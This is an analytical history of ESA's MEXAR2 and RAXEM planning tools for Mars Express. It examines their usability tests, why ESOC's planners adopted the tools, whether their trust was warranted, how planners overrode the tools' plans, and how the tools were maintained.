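Some of MEXAR2's solver settings, such as priorities and minimum dump duration, are closer to the planners' language, though the level of robustness still needs some explanation. Neither Cortellessa nor Cesta and their colleagues say whether the test led to these settings.

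Four participants are enough to find many of an interface's faults. If a fault affects one user in three, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of four people will run into it. For a fault that affects one in ten, the chance is about 34%. But such a small test cannot show how often planners would make mistakes, and with only one untrained participant it cannot measure the effect of training. Cortellessa and colleagues do not report how many participants chose at random or whether the plans they picked were good.

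### Testing MEXAR2 on experts and planners

The developers of MEXAR2 began with a heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators try out an interface and judge it against a list of recognised usability principles. They evaluated an intermediate version, so they still had time to fix the problems found.

Cesta and colleagues describe the evaluators for this method as usability experts "or/and system developers", so some of them may have been judging their own work. People who built a program know what its labels mean and can easily overlook a confusing one. The evaluators nevertheless found several faults:

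- The screen gave users too little feedback about what the program was doing.
- Some of the wording came from the software instead of from the planners' work, and a relevant input dialogue was missing.
- The program had no help screens to guide users as they entered data.

These faults could have caused real difficulty. In the developers' tests, one plan took more than five minutes to compute, and without feedback a planner might not know whether the program was still working. The unfamiliar wording also resembled the problem that had confused the prototype's testers. The developers say later releases corrected every fault with a high severity rating.

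They then ran a think-aloud test of the final version with its real users. Cesta and colleagues report only that it "confirmed the general effectiveness of the interaction". The users also said in the final interview that they were satisfied. The paper does not give the number of participants in the test or the interview, the tasks they performed, or any faults that remained. Rabenau and colleagues, who include two of the developers, also call the interface easy to use and intuitive.

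Dump planning was these participants' job, so their results are much better evidence than those from the four people who tested the prototype. Even a handful of them might have been a large part of the planning team. However, they had probably been using MEXAR2 for some time, since the developers describe the interface as newer than the version that entered daily use in February 2005. Experienced users learn to avoid a program's awkward features, so they may not notice problems that would trouble a new colleague. The test is reasonable evidence that the regular planners could work with the tool, but weaker evidence that it was easy to learn.

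### From persuasion to access

The screens changed once the main aim was to give planners access to the solver rather than to persuade ESA's staff to trust it. Input panels, result files and a table of data balances replaced the linked charts, and a plain table of saved plans replaced the Solution Explorer's branching tree. Planners got charts again when the developers added ESA's visualisation tool.

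In the same paper, Cesta and colleagues still say that the interface should help users understand what the solver is doing and trust it more. But by then the developers probably had less need to persuade the planners, because the planners could run the program on their own data and check the results.

This history makes it hard to argue that transparency caused ESA to adopt MEXAR2. By the developers' account, the prototype's displays convinced ESA's staff, yet the prototype never entered operations. MEXAR2 showed less of its internal model, and the planners used it every day. They also seem to have started using it before its interface was finished. Rabenau and colleagues write that planners could use an early version in operations after some tests and corrections, and they mention the "user-friendly" interface only when describing the final version.

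Transparency may still have helped. Planners could read MEXAR2's dump plans from the start, in formats they already knew, so it was never a complete black box. The prototype may also have earned the goodwill that gave MEXAR2 a chance. But by the time of MEXAR2, the developers had changed much more than the interface, including the data they worked with and the tool's connections to ESOC's other software. The usability studies did not compare planners who saw more of the solver's workings with planners who saw less, so they cannot isolate the effect of transparency.

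### Was the trust warranted?

Planners' trust in a program is warranted if they rely on it only as far as its reliability justifies. Usability studies do not measure whether trust is warranted, because people can find a display clear and use it correctly even when the plan it shows is wrong. In the earlier example of grouped data, a chart drawn from the solver's records would not show the loss of 5 Mbit.

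A better test would give mission planners a mixture of sound and faulty plans and record which ones they accepted. Neither Cortellessa and colleagues nor Cesta and colleagues describe such a test. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar one, in which 30 people recruited online judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional search program that was always right. The others used the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of their plans to be wrong. With one version, participants saw an explanation of whether the plan worked, and with another they could ask for a revision.

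Each participant judged two plans from each planner and rated their trust on a scale of 1 to 7. They gave one rating after seeing the plan and another after learning the outcome or seeing the revision.

| Planner | Correct judgements (out of 2) | First trust rating | Second trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search program | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanations | 1.76 | No significant difference from the plain model | No significant difference from the plain model |
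| Language model with revisions | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

Participants trusted the search program far more, although it explained nothing. Adding explanations to the language model's plans did not significantly change their trust. If mission planners behaved the same way, they would have come to trust MEXAR2 mainly because its plans kept working. But Chen and colleagues told participants whether the search program's plans were correct, whereas mission planners had to find this out for themselves. The glass box might therefore have increased trust indirectly, since a clear display could have made it easier to see that the plans were good.

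The explanations appeared to improve people's judgement of the plans, but this may only be because the explanations included the answer. Participants judged the plain model's plans before learning whether they were correct. When there was an explanation, they judged the plan after reading in it whether the plan was correct.

Letting users ask for revisions is relevant to the developers' other idea, that users should take part in solving the problem. Participants trusted the model slightly more when they could ask for a revision, but they judged its plans slightly less accurately. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, letting people influence a plan can make them trust it more without making them better at spotting its faults.

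Some explanations seem to increase trust, at least outside planning. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment that compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. Only the interval counterfactual significantly improved both understanding of the model and demonstrated trust in it. A counterfactual explanation tells users how the input would have to change to give a different result, and the interval version gives a range of values instead of a single one. In the two-store example with a 60-Mbit window and a 10-Mbit loss, the explanation might be that no data would be lost if the window could carry 70 Mbit or more. To learn this from MEXAR2, a planner would have to change the input and compute the plan again.

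Planners may not need explanations of the solver's decisions very often. In *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving*, Cortellessa and Cesta (2005) report an experiment with another problem-solving system in which people turned to explanations more often when the solving failed. The comparable case in MEXAR2 is a plan that loses data, where the planner has to decide whether the loss is unavoidable. The program's message area gave some feedback about the solver's decisions, but Cesta and colleagues do not describe a function that explains why a downlink window cannot carry all the data. The developers had suggested adding that kind of explanation to the prototype.

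## How the tool entered daily use and kept its place

ESOC had the prototype, with its linked charts, from May 2002, but the planners never used it in operations. MEXAR2 went from a first proposal to daily use in about eight months. The same institute wrote both programs for the same problem, and some of the same people at ESOC supported both. Comparing them is therefore the best available way to find out why the planners accepted MEXAR2, though several explanations remain possible.

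### A study with no spacecraft to plan for

MEXAR came out of an ESA study, "Efficient Planning Algorithms for an Interplanetary Mission", which ran from November 2000 to July 2002. The study's aim was to demonstrate AI techniques on a planning problem from Mars Express. Cesta and colleagues say they chose the problem together with the mission's planning experts. They delivered MEXAR thirteen months before launch.

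They say the study stayed at the level of a "nice demo" because they lacked real data. The spacecraft had not yet flown, and they could not get data from a realistic simulation either, so nobody could test the program's plans against actual operations. Rabenau and colleagues instead blame incomplete requirements and missing interface descriptions.

The two explanations are compatible. According to Cesta and colleagues, the mission introduced some of the constraints on dump plans later, to cope with problems that came up in flight, so nobody could have specified them in 2002. Both accounts attribute the failure to circumstances, and neither mentions planners who distrusted the plans or disliked the screens. This omission may be tact, since the two groups were working together again by the time they wrote. It is also possible that nobody expected more than a demonstration from the study, since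 a contract for one may include no money for putting a program into service.

Mars Express reached Mars in December 2003, and the planners scheduled its data dumps by hand until the work overwhelmed them. A program designed for this job had been at ESOC for nineteen months, but neither account reports that anyone tried it. The planners turned instead to a Visual Basic program on an office PC. Evidently, hard and dull work was not enough to make them adopt an untested tool, even one whose charts had impressed ESA's staff.

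### From a workshop to daily use

Contact resumed in June 2004. Rabenau and colleagues trace MEXAR2 to a session of the International Workshop on Planning and Scheduling for Space at ESOC, where the study team offered to build an operational prototype from its earlier software. This was probably the 2004 workshop, whose proceedings include a paper by Oddi and Policella on a maximum-flow method for downlink plans. If so, the developers brought a new algorithm as well as an offer of help. ESOC had not been seeking artificial intelligence, but by Rabenau's account MEXAR2 became the first AI-based tool in operational use on the ground there.

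This time the developers could study real data files, and senior planners explained the constraints to them. Rabenau and colleagues write that experience with the earlier dump tool, a Visual Basic program, let the team assemble requirements and operational data "within a very short time". The planners knew what was wrong with that tool and which files it read and wrote, so they could say what a better one should do and supply much of what the 2002 study had lacked.

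Development took three months, compared with about twenty for the original study. Cesta and colleagues credit the prototype with an "impressive speed up", which is plausible, because they already had a model of the problem and knew how the mission made its plans. They also say that connecting the solver to ESOC's data flow took significant work. That connection is necessary for daily use but not for a demonstration.

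The planners began using the tool before it was finished. Several more versions followed, each with added functions. The planning team tested every delivery and wrote anomaly reports, the developers quickly sent corrections, and the planners started using the improved version. Neither Rabenau nor Cesta and their colleagues say how many anomalies the planners reported or how serious they were. The reports show that the planners were looking for faults and finding them, which gave them a better reason to trust the tool than a good presentation would have.

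### Three months beside the old procedure

Before MEXAR2 became the main tool, ESOC tested it for three months "back to back" with the existing semi-manual procedure. In such a test, engineers run the old and new systems on the same work so that they can compare the results and still use the old system if the new one fails.

If the three months ran up to February 2005, they began around November 2004 and fell mostly in the period when the link was slowest. That would have made the test hard, because a slow link leaves little spare time to make up for a bad decision.

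Three months of testing could not rule out occasional bad plans. By the earlier estimate, the planners could have made between 45 and 90 pairs of plans in that time. If they made 90 with MEXAR2 and all were good, a true failure rate of about one plan in thirty would still be compatible with that record at the 95% confidence level. With 45 plans, the figure is about one in fifteen. At a plan every day or two, one failure in thirty means a bad plan every month or two. The program also kept changing during these months, so the planners had tested the version they finally relied on with fewer plans than the total.

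Comparing MEXAR2 with the old procedure could also show only that MEXAR2 did at least as well as the planners had before. It would not have revealed Tresoldi's later finding that the same cases could be handled with about 41% fewer dumps.

### Why the planners accepted it

The people involved have given at least six reasons for the tool's success: it took over tedious work, it had proved itself against existing practice, it left the surrounding files alone, it left planners in control, its interface made the problem understandable, and its developers responded quickly. All six are believable. Comparing the tool with the earlier dump tool helps to weigh them, because the planners also adopted that one, although nobody had designed it to win their trust.

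| | MEXAR (2002) | Earlier dump tool (2004) | MEXAR2 (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners already faced the task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real mission data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output that ESOC's planning system could use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Display of the solver's internal model | Yes, in detail | None described | Limited |
| Trial beside the existing method | No | Not reported | Three months |
| Developers correcting faults during use | No | Not reported | Yes |
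| Used in operations | No | Yes | Yes |

In this comparison, a visible model is the weakest explanation for why operators accepted the tool. The prototype had already shown that such a model was not enough. It was probably not necessary either, since the planners relied for months on an earlier dump tool that apparently had no such display. Cortellessa and colleagues had called good interaction with the user a key to success, but that was before any version had been in operation.

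The planners needed relief from the old way of working, which Donati called "tedious, time-consuming" in ESA's 2008 article. The unused prototype shows that this need wasn't enough to get a tool adopted either. But the need explains why the planners were willing to spend time testing a new tool in the autumn of 2004, when they had little to spare.

The evidence gives better support to unchanged interfaces as a reason for the tool's acceptance. They made the tool easy to try, and trying a new method is less risky when people can return to the old one the next morning. Compatible files were also nearly a necessary condition, since a plan that the planning system cannot read is useless.

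It is harder to tell from this period whether control mattered. The developers designed for it from the start, but nobody at ESOC used the prototype's options for choosing among algorithms or improving a plan step by step. The planners' later requests, made after they had used the developers' tools for several years, are better evidence.

Rabenau and colleagues write approvingly of the developers' quick corrections, which were possible partly because of how the program was built. In ESA's article, Nicola Policella, one of the original developers, says the model-based approach let the team improve the prototype rapidly and add requirements that would otherwise have meant a costly redesign. By then he was a research fellow at ESOC, so one of the people who knew the solver best was on site.

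The developers' explanations stress the parts they made. In *Deploying Interactive Mission Planning Tools*, a retrospective on ten years of work for ESA, Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues (2011) emphasize their modelling of the problem, their constraint-based algorithms and the services for users. ISTC-CNR's maintenance page likewise credits efficient planning methods and careful interaction design. The account led by Rabenau gives more space to files, test deliveries and corrections. Each group was probably describing the work it had seen most closely.

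### How much one case can settle

The prototype failed even though a clear interface, capable researchers and supporters inside ESOC were all present in 2002. Together, these were not enough, though they may still have been necessary.

The changes between the two attempts are much harder to rank, because at least six came within a few months of each other: the real data, the requirements, the file formats, the trial alongside the old procedure, the quick corrections and the solver itself. Any one of them, or any combination, could have led the operators to accept the tool.

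It is hard to imagine planners using a program that could not read their files, however well it performed. The record does not show whether they would have kept using the tool if its developers had supplied the right formats and then left, or if ESOC had skipped the parallel trial. The three months of parallel running may have convinced them, or they may have decided in the first week and continued the trial because procedure required it.

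To answer such questions, researchers would need to compare several control centres that adopted similar tools in different ways, or at least interview planners at the time of the switch. The published interview took place after the tool was established, when people tend to remember a decision as more obvious than it was.

### Giving the same team the commands

ESOC followed MEXAR2 with RAXEM, a similar program for sending commands, which went into operation in late summer 2007. Rabenau and colleagues write that it was under development "as a direct result" of MEXAR2's success.

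Each command to Mars Express carries its execution time and waits in an on-board queue until then. The planners group related commands into files and send more than fifty files a week. RAXEM schedules when to send each one and, where possible, reserves a backup window on a different ground station. Order and timing matter more for these files than for science data. Cesta and colleagues explain in their paper on RAXEM that a file that arrives incomplete could leave the spacecraft pointing somewhere in space with no instructions for what to do next. ESOC had seen MEXAR2 lose or save observations, and it now let the same group plan something the spacecraft's safety depended on, which suggests confidence in them.

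That confidence did not extend automatically to the new program. Cesta and colleagues end their paper with an informal comment from the users, who recalled some initial scepticism that an AI-based tool could do better than "a team of highly-experienced engineers". By the summer of 2007 MEXAR2 had been in use for two and a half years. The sceptics may have been other engineers, but people at ESOC seem to have judged each tool on its own task rather than trusting AI planning in general because one tool had worked.

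The users also commented that nobody had chosen to plan the uplink by hand since RAXEM's introduction, although they still could. This is stronger evidence than a statement of satisfaction, because it describes what people did when they had a choice. Four of the paper's nine authors were long-standing ESOC staff, and its evaluation section is written from their point of view.

The section also describes how users checked the plans, which no account of MEXAR2 does. Most of the remaining effort went into checking RAXEM's solution. When the planners added or replaced a file, they usually rechecked only the parts of the plan that had changed. Checking took longer when the uplink windows were short or infrequent, though the program's running time stayed the same. So the users no longer made the plans themselves but still reviewed them, at least in the first year. The charts helped them do this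 by showing a missing file as a gap in the timeline.

The paper reports a saving of about four to six hours a week and a fall in working hours "by a factor of 4-6". These figures can both be true. For example, if the time needed for a week's uplink fell from six hours to an hour and twelve minutes, the saving would be 4.8 hours and the work would have fallen by a factor of five.

RAXEM also removed some human mistakes. People had filled in forms by hand for files with long, similar names, and occasionally left a file out or sent it twice. Users reported that these mistakes had stopped and that a new user could usually learn the tool within an hour.

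### RAXEM 2 and the right to overrule

Planners still used a separate, semi-manual procedure to turn RAXEM's results into Spacon Instruction Forms, which list the files the controller on duty should send and when. Bernardi, Cesta and Cortellessa explain in *Deploying RAXEM 2* that any change to the program's decisions therefore happened outside the program, which had no information about it. This qualifies the users' comment. Nobody planned the uplink from scratch, but the planners apparently overruled the tool often enough for the developers to treat it as a problem.

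The planners asked for a new version that would produce the forms itself. They also wanted to replace the planned times with their own, and the program had to accept whatever they entered, warn them of possible problems and update its model of the spacecraft. This request is the best evidence that control mattered to them, because they were experienced users of a tool that worked and still asked for a better way to override its plans. It does not show that control was why they accepted the tool in 2005.

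RAXEM 2 also automatically labels each form with the name of the engineer who created it. It logs every work session and every command file, and keeps a database with the history of all files since the first one the mission sent. Bernardi and colleagues say that one purpose is to track responsibility. Nothing comparable appears in the descriptions of MEXAR2. Someone could use RAXEM 2's records to count how often engineers changed the program's plan, and in which direction, but no such count has appeared in the papers on either version.

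One of the developers' tests shows why a user might want to intervene. The program can send a file with full confirmation, where the spacecraft acknowledges it only after processing every command, or with reduced confirmation, where the acknowledgement comes earlier. For a file of *n* commands the times are

*full = 2L + n(u + p)*

*reduced = 2L + nu*

where *L* is the time a signal takes to reach the spacecraft, *u* the time to upload one command and *p* the time to process it. With made-up values of 12 minutes for *L*, 300 commands, and one second each for *u* and *p*, full confirmation takes 34 minutes and reduced confirmation 29. Sending two such files together with full confirmation takes 44 minutes instead of 68, because they share the wait for the signal.

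The test used 59 files from February 2008, six of which had to go up in the first available window. RAXEM 2 gave the first three full confirmation and the next two reduced confirmation, which left no room for the sixth. It handles files in order of urgency and does not revise earlier choices, so it could not switch the first three to reduced confirmation to make room. When the user told it to send those three with reduced confirmation, all six fitted. A person who understood the trade-off could make up for a weakness in a fairly simple algorithm, but the developers had set up this case themselves and knew where the difficulty lay.

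Users told the developers that warnings from RAXEM 2's consistency checks had in some cases stopped operators from making mistakes that would have led to a failed uplink. They also reported that the tool had worked each time they lost an uplink window and needed a new plan quickly.

As with MEXAR2, the users ran the new version alongside the old one, though only for a short period, which may explain why the sources disagree about when daily use began. Bernardi and colleagues put it in March 2009. According to ISTC-CNR's *TOOLS*, the record of a maintenance contract for 2008, daily use began in autumn 2008, and Bernardi and Cesta called the new version "recently deployed" in a manuscript dated December 2008. ESOC probably installed it that autumn and stopped using the old version in March.

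Users said that the tool had cut an engineer's work from about five hours to less than one. It isn't clear what the five hours refer to. Manual planning before the first RAXEM must have taken close to that long, and if that is what they refer to, the two papers report much the same saving twice. If they refer to RAXEM together with the forms, the saving is new.

RAXEM 2's record was still short. Bernardi and two colleagues wrote in 2009 that it had always produced correct plans "so far", which means over months rather than years. The 2008 paper had called RAXEM's plans error-free, while the 2009 paper mentions corner cases, unlikely in daily work, in which that version had not behaved as expected. Both statements may be accurate, since a program can work without error in daily use and still contain faults that nobody has triggered. Bernardi and both colleagues belonged to ISTC-CNR, so the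 2009 paper's reports from users are second-hand. They describe the whole history as "a trustful relationship" between users and developers, and thank Rabenau for pushing them to improve the program through several intermediate versions.

### A prize, and more commissions

In 2007 the developers' paper *An Innovative Product for Space Mission Planning* won the Best Application Paper award at ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling. ESA lists the award under the paper on its page about the tools, but reported in a 2008 news article that MEXAR2 itself won a prize for "best application". The difference matters a little because the reviewers judged the paper and could not check overtime or lost data at ESOC. The award came more than two years after the planners adopted the tool, so it cannot have influenced their decision, though it may have made the next contract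 easier to justify.

The ESA article also quotes Ari Jónsson, a former NASA researcher who had worked on the planning tool for the agency's Mars rovers. He called MEXAR2 "a trailblazer" and named it in a keynote speech as one of three outstanding AI applications in mission operations. He was independent of ESA and ISTC-CNR, but he belonged to the field whose success he was describing and presumably relied on the same published accounts.

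ISTC-CNR later built a tool for the mission's long-term plans. *Looking for MrSPOCK*, by Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, describes the steps that led to the tool's first release. But ESOC did not depend on a single supplier. *An Automatic Planning and Scheduling System for the Mars Express Uplink Scheduling*, by Donati, Policella and colleagues (2011), presents another program for the uplink problem that RAXEM addresses. Its authors include Rabenau, as well as Righini and Tresoldi, whose downlink program had produced shorter plans than MEXAR2. Whether ESOC ever used their uplink scheduler in place of RAXEM 2 is unknown.

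### Maintenance and present status

A tool like this needs continual maintenance because instruments, ground stations and operating rules change. During the 2008 contract, the developers updated MEXAR2 to meet new requirements from the planners. According to ISTC-CNR's *TOOLS2*, a four-year agreement to maintain and improve both tools followed, running from the end of 2008 to the end of 2012, and the parties renewed it each year if ESA confirmed the mission. Because renewal depended on the future of Mars Express, five consecutive years of contracts are weaker evidence of satisfaction with the tool than they might seem.

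A further MEXAR2 project ran from January 2014 to December 2020. Its tasks were to update the operating model, change the optimisation algorithms, improve performance and "remove malfunctions". The last task suggests that faults still turned up after nearly a decade of use, but ISTC-CNR gives no examples. On its page, ISTC-CNR says that the tool "is still in use" and supports the planners' daily work.

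The page is undated, but the project's identifier includes the year 2019, so the statement may come from around then. The page's "ongoing" label is weak evidence that the project is still running, because ISTC-CNR's page for the agreement that ended in 2012 has the same label.

The evidence for later years is thin. The 2024 history by Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues still describes an artificial intelligence system as producing the detailed dump plan, which suggests MEXAR2 or a system descended from it. The spacecraft continues to operate. ESA's *Mars Express updates software, potentially extending spacecraft lifetime* (2025) reports that controllers at ESOC had sent up new software to spare its worn gyroscopes, but this update concerns pointing, not dump planning. Whether the planners still use MEXAR2 in 2026 is unclear. ESOC could have replaced it without an announcement, since control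 centres rarely publicise a change of planning software.

### Continued use and well-founded trust

If MEXAR2 was in use from 2005 until about 2019, the planners relied on it for some fourteen years. Confidence in its results was not necessarily the only reason, since keeping a familiar tool can be sensible even when a better one exists. By 2010 ESOC's procedures were built around MEXAR2, new planners had learned the job with it, and a maintenance contract was in place. Tresoldi's program offered shorter plans from 2007 onwards, but it required a commercial solver, and switching would have meant another round of integration and testing.

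Much of the trust also seems to have been justified. The planners had tested the program before they relied on it, and the mission gave them a regular check afterwards. If a plan let new data overwrite an observation, the data would be missing on the ground, and the instrument team waiting for them would have good reason to complain. A tool that often caused such losses would probably not have stayed in use for fourteen years. None of the papers by the developers or the planners describes a MEXAR2 plan that went wrong in flight, but they were writing about a success they had contributed to and may have left out failures.

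The check worked only for faults that leave a gap in the data. A plan with far more dumps than necessary still returns all the data to Earth, so planners who looked only at what reached the ground would have had no reason to suspect a problem.
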